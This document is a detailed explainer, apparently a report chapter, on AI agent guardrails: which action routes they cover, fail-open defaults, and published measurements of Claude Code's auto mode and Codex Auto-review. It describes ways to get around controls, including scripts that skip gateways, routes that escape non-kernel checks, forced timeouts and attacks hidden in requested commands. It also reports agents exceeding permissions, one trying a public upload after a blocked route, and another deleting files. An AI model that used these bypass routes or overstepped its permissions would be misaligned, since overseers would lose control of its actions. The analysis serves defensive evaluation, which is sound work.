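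A benchmark's designers choose how often harm occurs in it. Half of ATBench's runs are unsafe, and every attacked run in AgentDojo contains an injection, while most of a company's runs may be safe and free of injections. Miss rates and false-block rates can carry over to a company only if its cases are about as hard to judge as the benchmark's. Even then, the share of alarms that are correct will differ, because it depends on how often harm occurs.

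The simulated data are also tidier than most companies' records. How often an agent confuses two customers, as Priya's did, depends on the company's own records and search tools. The same is true of mistakes caused by an outdated permission, a badly described tool or a refund rule with an unwritten exception. Simulated customers can also introduce error, because a gain such as JevAct's can depend on which model plays the customer.

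A company can use published benchmarks to reject weak guardrails, such as a filter that misses most attacks on an agent like its own. To estimate how a guardrail would perform in its own work, the company would need to test it on copies of its own tools with invented records, use tasks that its staff give the agent, and let each run continue after the guardrail blocks an action. Even then, the test covers only the tools that the testers connected. In a benchmark, every tool call usually passes through the guardrail, but an agent on a company's network may also have a command line, a browser or a second set of credentials that no guardrail checks.

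## Which actions a guardrail sees, and what happens when it fails

A guardrail can block only the actions that reach it. Complete mediation is the principle that every action must pass the check before it takes effect. *Metis* (2026) counts it, along with least privilege, among the classic principles of computer protection. Proofs about guardrails, such as LeanGuard's, depend on complete mediation.

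Operating systems come close to complete mediation for ordinary programs. A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes the system call as the only legal interface to the kernel. Agents have no equivalent single interface. If one of an agent's tools can run programs, those programs can change files, start other programs and contact other computers without any further tool calls.

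Suppose Priya's company enforces its rule on email recipients at a gateway, but also gives the agent a command line for preparing reports. The agent writes a script that prepares a report and emails it. The harness may check the command that starts the script, but the gateway never receives a request to send an email, so it doesn't check the recipient. This can happen even when the rule is correct and there is no attacker.

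*Metis* therefore argues that a gate must report which routes it covers. Similar actions may get different checks even within a single product. Claude Code, for example, exempts some file edits from its classifier. Developers can also overestimate coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, originally claimed that all 123 routes from agent to system went through a check. A later test counted 59 routes, of which 43 went through a check, and the author withdrew the claim.

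### Rule violations inside scripts

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often checks on tool calls miss indirect actions. They took 38 rules, such as "run tests before committing", from the instruction files that software projects write for coding agents. For each rule, a model generated two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One broke it in a direct tool call, one in a script, and one in a supporting file that looked harmless.

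Three controls that worked on tool calls, including a version of FIDES, detected 34% to 40% of the violations and almost none of those in supporting files. ActPlane, the researchers' own system, enforces rules in the kernel and detected 77.2%. The test favours ActPlane because two-thirds of the violations were indirect. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, mostly because a model had translated the rules too broadly. The other three did so in 24 to 28.

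A kernel normally refuses an operation with a generic error, which doesn't help the agent comply. ActPlane detected about as many violations with generic errors as when it explained the rule, but the agent then complied in only 31% of the detected cases, compared with 98% with explanations. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

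Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, offer a way to measure coverage for different kinds of control. They list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, in nine families:

| Family | Routes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In-process work | 2 | The harness runs a function in its own memory, or uses files and connections directly |
| Launched programs | 2 | The agent starts a program, which may keep running after the tool call ends |
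| Network connections | 2 | Code contacts an outside address, or a local service that may pass the request on |
| Remote tool calls | 1 | The harness sends a request to a tool server over the network |
| Local tool calls | 2 | The harness sends a request to a tool server on the same machine |
| Nested tool calls | 1 | One tool calls another |
| Delegation | 1 | The agent gives work to another agent |
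| Deferred work | 1 | A scheduler or similar service runs a task later |
| Other channels | 3 | The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call, or exchanges other kinds of request with a tool server |

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out which routes a control would check from each of eight placements, including one with no control. In some cases, an action needs no check because a separate mechanism, such as a network filter, prevents it.

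| Placement | Routes checked | Routes prevented | Depends on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The harness's own permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
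| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Control in the kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Five routes escape every placement below the kernel:

- files and connections that the harness's own code uses directly
- requests through a local service
- tasks left with a scheduler
- programs that outlive the call that started them
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

A kernel-level control can check four of these. Whether it checks the scheduled task depends on which kernel events it monitors. It can't check a function that runs entirely in the harness's memory, because that function makes no request to the kernel.

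By this analysis, adding a gateway to the harness's permissions does not increase the number of routes checked, though it does add information, such as the full content of the request. The count for the two together may be slightly too low, because the analysis lists nested tool calls as unchecked for the combination, even though it lists a gateway alone as able to check them in some set-ups.

Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of direct operations, which they say harness permissions don't check. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code can run a company's own checks, called hooks, before nearly every tool call, including file edits. So the count for a particular harness may differ from the count for its general type.

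### Decision logs compared with the kernel's record

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues had a harness called Pi perform the same 15 actions under each placement. Seven were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials. Software replayed the actions without a language model, so they were the same in every run.

A separate sensor recorded kernel activity, and the researchers compared this record with the control's decision log. Any action in the kernel record without a matching decision had bypassed the control. The comparison also tested whether the control had stopped the actions it refused, because a stopped action should leave no sign in the kernel record that it took effect.

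| Control tested | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Pi's permissions plus Microsoft's gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 |

With Pi's permissions and the gateway combined, eight of the 15 actions took effect unchecked. Some of these actions started programs, although the analysis lists launching programs as a route that harness permissions check. In the test, the harness's own code apparently started these programs directly, without a tool call.

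ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and blocking one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it didn't monitor the relevant kernel events. The 13 routes in the analysis are therefore the most that a control in the kernel could check, and an actual product may check far fewer. These results don't contradict ActPlane's own test, which used rules about commands and files. ActPlane also failed to load on two other kernel versions that the researchers tried.

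The two controls missed different actions, so a company running both would have checked 14 of the 15 if neither had interfered with the other. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls in the harness and the kernel but did not test this combination.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other eleven come from analysis alone. The list of routes may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it in discussion with two AI models. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision, so a gateway that approved every request would get a perfect score for the routes it covers.

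### Wide coverage and little meaning

A control in the kernel can observe the most routes, but it has the least information about what each action means. When an agent reads a file through a tool, a gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, while the kernel records that a process opened a file at a certain path. That record doesn't identify the tool call or the user's task, and it doesn't contain any of the file's text. The kernel also records events from unrelated programs on the same machine.

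For Priya's email, a kernel-level control might record a connection to the mail service. It could block the connection, but it could not distinguish between the two Novaks, because the recipient is inside the message. A gateway would receive the recipient and the text if the agent sent the email through it.

Some vendors therefore monitor both. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* describes a product that records tool calls in the harness and processes in the kernel. According to an early figure from Sysdig, the kernel records about seven processes for each action in an agent's own log, so a company would have a lot of detail to match to individual tool calls.

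A company can also close a route instead of checking it. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked network traffic that bypassed the gateway, both of the test's direct connections failed. Removing the command line from Priya's agent would stop it from writing and running its own email script, but the agent would then need another way to prepare reports.

Vendors can help by publishing what their guardrails miss. HOL's *Non-coverage contract* says that its guardrail's coverage varies with the harness, the version and the type of event, and promises to disclose blind spots. Coverage can also depend on timing. Cursor's *Hooks*, the documentation for a coding tool, warns that cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment where hooks don't run. An agent can't change files there, but it can read them unchecked.

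### A test action that must be refused

A guardrail can be running but unable to block anything, for example because it hasn't loaded its rules yet. Before each measurement, guardscope performs an action that the rules must deny. The measurement starts only if the guardrail refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this test, the researchers could mistake a guardrail that was still starting up for one that doesn't cover a route.

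Companies can use the same test on their own guardrails. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* supplies a harmless prompt that the service always blocks, so administrators can check the service's connection to Microsoft's agents. The prompt does not test how well the service recognises real attacks.

A guardrail has to be tested through the live agent. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user's script denied a forbidden command when run by hand but allowed it when Cursor ran the script. On Windows, Cursor had added an invisible character to the start of the data it sent. The script couldn't read the data, so its error handling allowed the command.

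### Time limits and defaults

A guardrail can also crash, lose its connection or answer too late. It fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the action stops. LeanGuard fails closed, while PolicyGuide fails open.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside threat-detection service. The service receives the user's request, recent messages, earlier tool results and the proposed inputs. Microsoft requires an answer in less than one second. If none arrives in time, the agent runs the tool as if the service had allowed it.

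That is too short for many model judges, including TS-Guard and GPT-4o, which both took more than a second per check in tests. If a company connected a judge this slow, the guardrail would appear configured, but its decisions would usually arrive too late to matter unless the company used faster hardware or a smaller model.

Administrators can change the response to late answers and errors from "Allow the agent to respond", the default, to "Block the query". But in a note on the same page, Microsoft says that the agent goes ahead if there is no decision within one second, and doesn't mention the setting. A company that chooses blocking should test it by making the service answer late. According to the documentation, the feature is a preview and doesn't cover older "classic" agents.

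Two coding tools also fail open by default:

| Product | Time limit | Default when the check fails | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio threat detection | 1 second | The tool runs | "Block the query" |
| Claude Code hooks | Set for each hook | The call continues to the normal permission check | `onFailure: "block"` |
| Cursor hooks | Set for each hook | The action goes ahead | `failClosed: true` |

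Time limits elsewhere can be much longer. Snowflake's coding agent gives hooks 60 seconds by default. Defaults can differ even between products from the same company. In Claude Code, a hook script that times out does not block the call, but in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a hook function that times out does. A mistyped file path is enough to disable a Claude Code hook with the default setting. To test the stricter setting, Anthropic suggests leaving the script missing and asking for a harmless command, which Claude Code should block.

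### How gaps and outages add to the miss rate

A harmful action is stopped only if it takes a checked route, the guardrail answers, and the answer is correct. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that take a checked route, *f* the share of checks that fail open, and *b* the guardrail's miss rate when it does answer. If the three are independent, the overall miss rate is

1 − *c* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*)

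Suppose 80% of harmful actions take a checked route, 2% of checks fail open (the action goes through unjudged), and the guardrail misses 5% of the harmful actions it judges. The overall miss rate is then about 25%. Eliminating the guardrail's errors of judgment would lower that only to about 22%, while sending 95% of harmful actions through a checked route would lower it to about 12%, even with the same errors. A benchmark that sends every action through a working guardrail measures only the share of judged harmful actions that the guardrail misses.

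The assumption of independence may be too favourable. If an attacker can make the check time out, checks on harmful actions will fail open more often than checks on other actions, and the attacker won't need to deceive the judge.

### Pressure to let actions through

If a guardrail fails closed, an outage in it stops every agent that depends on it. *Design Decisions*, the documentation for a tool that scans developers' prompts and the model's responses, explains why the tool allows everything through when an error occurs: "Blocking a developer's workflow due to infrastructure issues is unacceptable." Delay is a similar problem. Each scan took about 2.3 seconds until the tool's developer removed about 1.5 seconds of start-up time.

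Cursor's users have complained both about hooks that fail open and about hooks that fail closed. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, one user reported that Cursor allowed a command because the hook's reply denying it contained a formatting error. The forum respondent agreed that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, another user complained that Cursor had started blocking actions when a hook returned an empty reply, which earlier versions had accepted.

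Neither failing open nor failing closed suits every action. If an agent is looking up opening hours, a company may prefer a missed check to an interruption. For a refund or a deletion, a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. *Towards an Agent Operating System* proposes classifying tool calls by whether their effects can be reversed, and requiring extra authorisation for the irreversible ones. A company could use the same classification to decide which checks fail closed.

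Companies can also introduce blocking gradually. Sysdig's policies only send alerts at first, and the security team turns on blocking when it is ready. This gives the team time to correct rules that would interrupt ordinary work, but the guardrail stops nothing until blocking is on. Employees may then want to switch off a slow or overcautious check. Claude Code lets them disable their own hooks, but only an administrator can disable those the company manages centrally.

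## One guardrail measured in use: Claude Code's auto mode

Vendors rarely publish how often their guardrails are wrong. Bedrock Data's announcement of Agent DLP, for example, included no error rates. Auto mode is the guardrail in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic has published its design and several measurements of it, some from real use, and two university teams have also tested it. OpenAI has published similar but fewer figures for Auto-review, the equivalent guardrail in its coding agent Codex.

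Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Auto mode was still optional on the Enterprise plan at the time. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its apps on the same three plans, so the guardrail now also checks work unrelated to programming.

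### How auto mode decides

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of this could turn the prompts off, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Auto mode instead gives the decision to a model judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call:

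- Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

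The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, it runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before making the final decision. The second stage is slower and costs more, but most actions don't need it.

Both stages apply more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, switching off logs, or sending internal data to outsiders. They also compare each action with the user's request. Any action the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. Companies can add rules and list the services they trust.

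The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's text so the agent can't argue for a bad action, for example by claiming the user had already approved it. Removing tool results keeps out most text from attackers. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test set of real mistakes. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

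Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this design. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's input but does not remove the text. The classifier also checks work that one agent hands to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user.

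After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops instead.

### Three tests from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

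| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Acceptable calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses in both harmful sets. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because false blocks add up over long tasks. In 100 independent calls, at least one false block is almost certain at a rate of 8.5%, but the chance falls to about 33% at a rate of 0.4%.

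The 17% miss rate is the most important figure for accidents, but also the least precise. It is based on nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (The fast filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 52 actions also include only those that somebody noticed. If employees tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes as the classifier, the true miss rate is higher.

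When harmful calls are rare, a false-block rate of 0.4% can produce as many wrong blocks as correct ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 calls were harmful. The classifier would block about 41 of them, along with about 40 of the 9,950 acceptable calls, so about half of its blocks would be correct. If only five calls were harmful, fewer than one block in ten would be correct. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the calls in its first test set were harmless, so some of the roughly 40 calls blocked in that test may have been blocked correctly.

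In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user might have written "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the classifier's instructions have not fixed this without causing worse problems. Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned approval off, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

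### How carefully people review

Few users seem to review every action carefully. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if only 0.5% of prompts concerned harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.5%.

Other figures make inattention more plausible. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request. About 62% have at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. OpenAI has found the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sizeable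 minority of cases, employees had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python", which lets it run any Python program.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid a research company to recruit 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment, knowing that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic reports how auto mode handled the same commands, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

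| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Adding the testers as a second check would have helped little, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

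The study is good evidence that tired or uninterested reviewers approve dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about an engineer protecting her own company's database, because the testers had no code or customers of their own at risk. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for either side, and a high catch rate means little without one. The commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, but in ordinary work the hardest commands to judge look reasonable.

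Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

### Sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared the two forms of approval in customers' work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, rated 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

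Anthropic paid for this comparison, chose the sessions and ran the grading. It doesn't report how many sessions it examined or whether people checked the model's ratings. The larger problem is that users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every tool call by hand when he works on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the work in which a mistake causes serious harm, so they could lead to more harm even if manual review is no worse than auto mode.

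The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the software flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published rates, there would be 63 serious cases with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would have more serious cases despite its lower rate. Without the share of sessions flagged in each mode, readers can't tell which mode leads to less harm overall.

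Gusto's own analysis found at least one auto mode block in about 10% of its sessions. False blocks alone could produce this figure, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 acceptable calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Individual cases are better evidence of the classifier's usefulness. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

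The figures on output have the same weakness as those on harm. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, but this may partly reflect who switched to auto mode, since developers who run several agents at once have the most reason to switch. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, which is expected when it asks fewer questions.

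### Apollo Research's attacks

For two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to find ones the classifier would miss. It then shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project has unsaved work.

Apollo retested the classifier on other attacks that it had withheld from Anthropic, which are a better test because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version had also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the new one would miss just under 8% of them (half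 of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

Apollo supplied the attacks, but Anthropic published the results and did not report the number of attacks or the effect on false blocks. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

### Codex Auto-review

With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands there without asking. To go further, for example to use the network, it has to request permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews a request but gives Codex no new rights.

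The reviewing agent receives more than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the tool results and the messages that Codex has shown the user, though not Codex's hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself. It can therefore check which job a user meant, but an attacker's text can also reach it. The two companies' own figures, from March and April 2026, are:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
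|---|---|---|
| Blocks in employees' ordinary work | 0.4% of calls | 0.9% of reviewed requests; 0.07% of all actions |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of artificial ones |
| Leaks or injected actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial leaks | 0.7% of artificial injection cases |
| When the agent has to stop | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

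The companies used different cases, so the table doesn't show that Auto-review is more accurate. Artificial mistakes may be easier to recognise than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues do not give the number of cases, and their 0.7% miss rate covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate rises to 9.8% when they add destructive deletions and tampering. They say that most of these extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

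The low share of blocked actions depends on the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own work, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

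A sandbox limits the damage an unreviewed action can do, but the reviewer never sees harmful actions inside the workspace. OpenAI's experience suggests that the outer boundary matters a great deal. After GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI also restricts network access when its own staff use Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*).

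Trębacz and colleagues do not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Testers inside OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands. A model that deliberately hid its intentions could also write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Claude Code and Codex under the same attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed fraud or stolen a password.

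| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with checks off | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode. With auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced 720 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the result is better evidence of the effect of the models' training than of the guardrail's. The test is more informative about Codex's protections, which cut successful attacks by about 69%, though that reduction reflects the sandbox as well as the reviewer.

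If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4% by the 3/*n* rule. But the test had only 72 different scenarios, so the bound for new scenarios of the same kind is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who kept adjusting the text to a newer model and to auto mode might succeed more often, as adaptive attackers have against other defences.

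The comparison between the companies has further limits. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest level of reasoning and the Claude models at a lower one. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the comparison did not test the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that this could change them.

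OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate is compatible with Trajectory Labs' 5.83% because OpenAI measured how often the reviewer approved a harmful request, while Trajectory Labs measured how often an attack succeeded by any route. Auto-review checks an outside tool only if the tool's description or the user's settings require approval, so some of the successful attacks may have used browser actions that the reviewer never received.

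### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The least favourable result comes from the first independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in April 2026, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The requests covered four routine system administration tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The wording ranged from exact commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment also contained similar items that the agent should leave alone, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name.

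The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Ji and colleagues classified each one as acceptable or harmful and recorded whether auto mode had blocked it:

| Actions | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 exempt file edits | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

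Auto mode barely changed the overall outcome. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% when all the checks were off. The gain came entirely from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts but also blocked many that the user had asked for.

The 81% miss rate is far above Anthropic's 17%, and the exempt file edits explain only part of the gap. The agent often couldn't find the command it needed, so it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items instead. Auto mode let all of these edits through because it doesn't check edits inside the project folder. Without them, the miss rate is still 70%. The edits may also matter less in other companies, because changing a list in a project file deletes nothing from most real storage systems, although it can where such files control live systems, as Ji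 and colleagues point out.

The choice of tasks probably explains more. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. The classifier also lacks the information to tell such targets apart. It doesn't receive the list of jobs and their owners, because that list is a tool result, so a command to cancel a job looks routine whoever owns it. The test therefore measures the downside of hiding tool results, which Anthropic does to keep attackers' text away from the classifier.

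Two of the four tasks closely resemble Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block. In one, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name. In the other, a user asks the agent to delete old branches, and it also deletes them from the shared server. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode missed 17 of 32 harmful cancellations and 17 of 22 harmful branch deletions, so the classifier evidently doesn't apply Anthropic's rules consistently.

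The two tests also define harm differently. Ji and colleagues used a fixed rule that put any target outside the user's ticket, ownership and part of the system off limits. Claude Opus applied the rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels moves the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so errors by the grader can't explain the gap. But the rule counts every wrong target, including small mistakes that an employee might never notice, while Anthropic's set contains only mistakes that somebody noticed.

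Differences between versions explain little of the gap with the 17% figure, since the two tests took place within weeks of each other. Those differences matter more for the August figures, because by then Anthropic had given the classifier extra information about the state of a project's code. This information could help with deleted branches, but not with other people's jobs.

Ji and colleagues call their test a stress test and say its rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. A company whose staff give precise instructions about their own projects should expect results closer to Anthropic's. If staff often ask an agent to "tidy up" a system that several teams share, the stress test's higher rate is the more useful warning.

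### Harm hidden inside a requested command

Willison doubts, for example, that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing. The command looks like an ordinary project setup step, and the classifier never reads the code that does the damage. The classifier can read a harmful script if the agent wrote it in an earlier tool call, but not if the script was already in the project.

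In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness by giving agents 102 tasks in which the user asks for a harmless-sounding command, but the program it starts also deletes or overwrites a protected file. In one example, auto mode allowed the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, as the user had asked, but the command also removed three tables. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval at all.

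On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without approval and 14.8% with auto mode, while the share completed safely fell from 57.4% without approval to 44.0% with auto mode. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product, because they used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The runs without approval also used a different harness. They left Codex out because its sandbox permits changes within the workspace, so most of the harms would never have reached Auto-review.

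Their own system, Caper, runs each command in the agent's isolated workspace before a model decides whether to approve it. The model receives a short list of the command's effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the model rejects the command, the software undoes the command's changes to the workspace. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same models, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper also wrongly blocked fewer of the harmless versions of these tasks, 2.0% compared with 3.9%.

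Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who know about it, and a program could behave well during the trial run and cause damage later. Caper also works only for effects that software can reverse, so it cuts the workspace off from the network. Nobody can recall an email or a stolen password once it has left. Caper could check a script that Priya's agent writes to prepare a report, but a guardrail would still have to judge the email to Jana Novak before the agent sent it.

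## How organisations check that their guardrails work

Anthropic could measure auto mode's errors because it had thousands of tool calls from its own employees' work. A company that buys a guardrail has to find out whether it works with the company's own tools, rules and customers. Most published evidence on how companies do this comes from surveys, which usually record what managers believe about their controls and seldom record whether anyone has tested them.

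### Three survey figures

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a press release from a security non-profit, reports that agents have exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. IBM (2026) reports that AI adoption is outpacing governance at 77% of organisations. According to the accounting and consulting firm EY, 85% of executives whose firms use agentic AI say some systems act without real-time human involvement. This figure most likely comes from the AI Risk and Governance Survey, which EY (2026) announced on 15 September. Neely (2026) describes the survey's sample in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*.

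| Figure | Who answered | What they reported | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 53% | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | Zenity |
| EY, 85% | Probably the 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | Some agentic systems act without real-time human involvement | EY |
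| IBM, 77% | 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies, January to April 2026 | AI adoption is already outpacing current governance capabilities | IBM, working with Oxford Economics |

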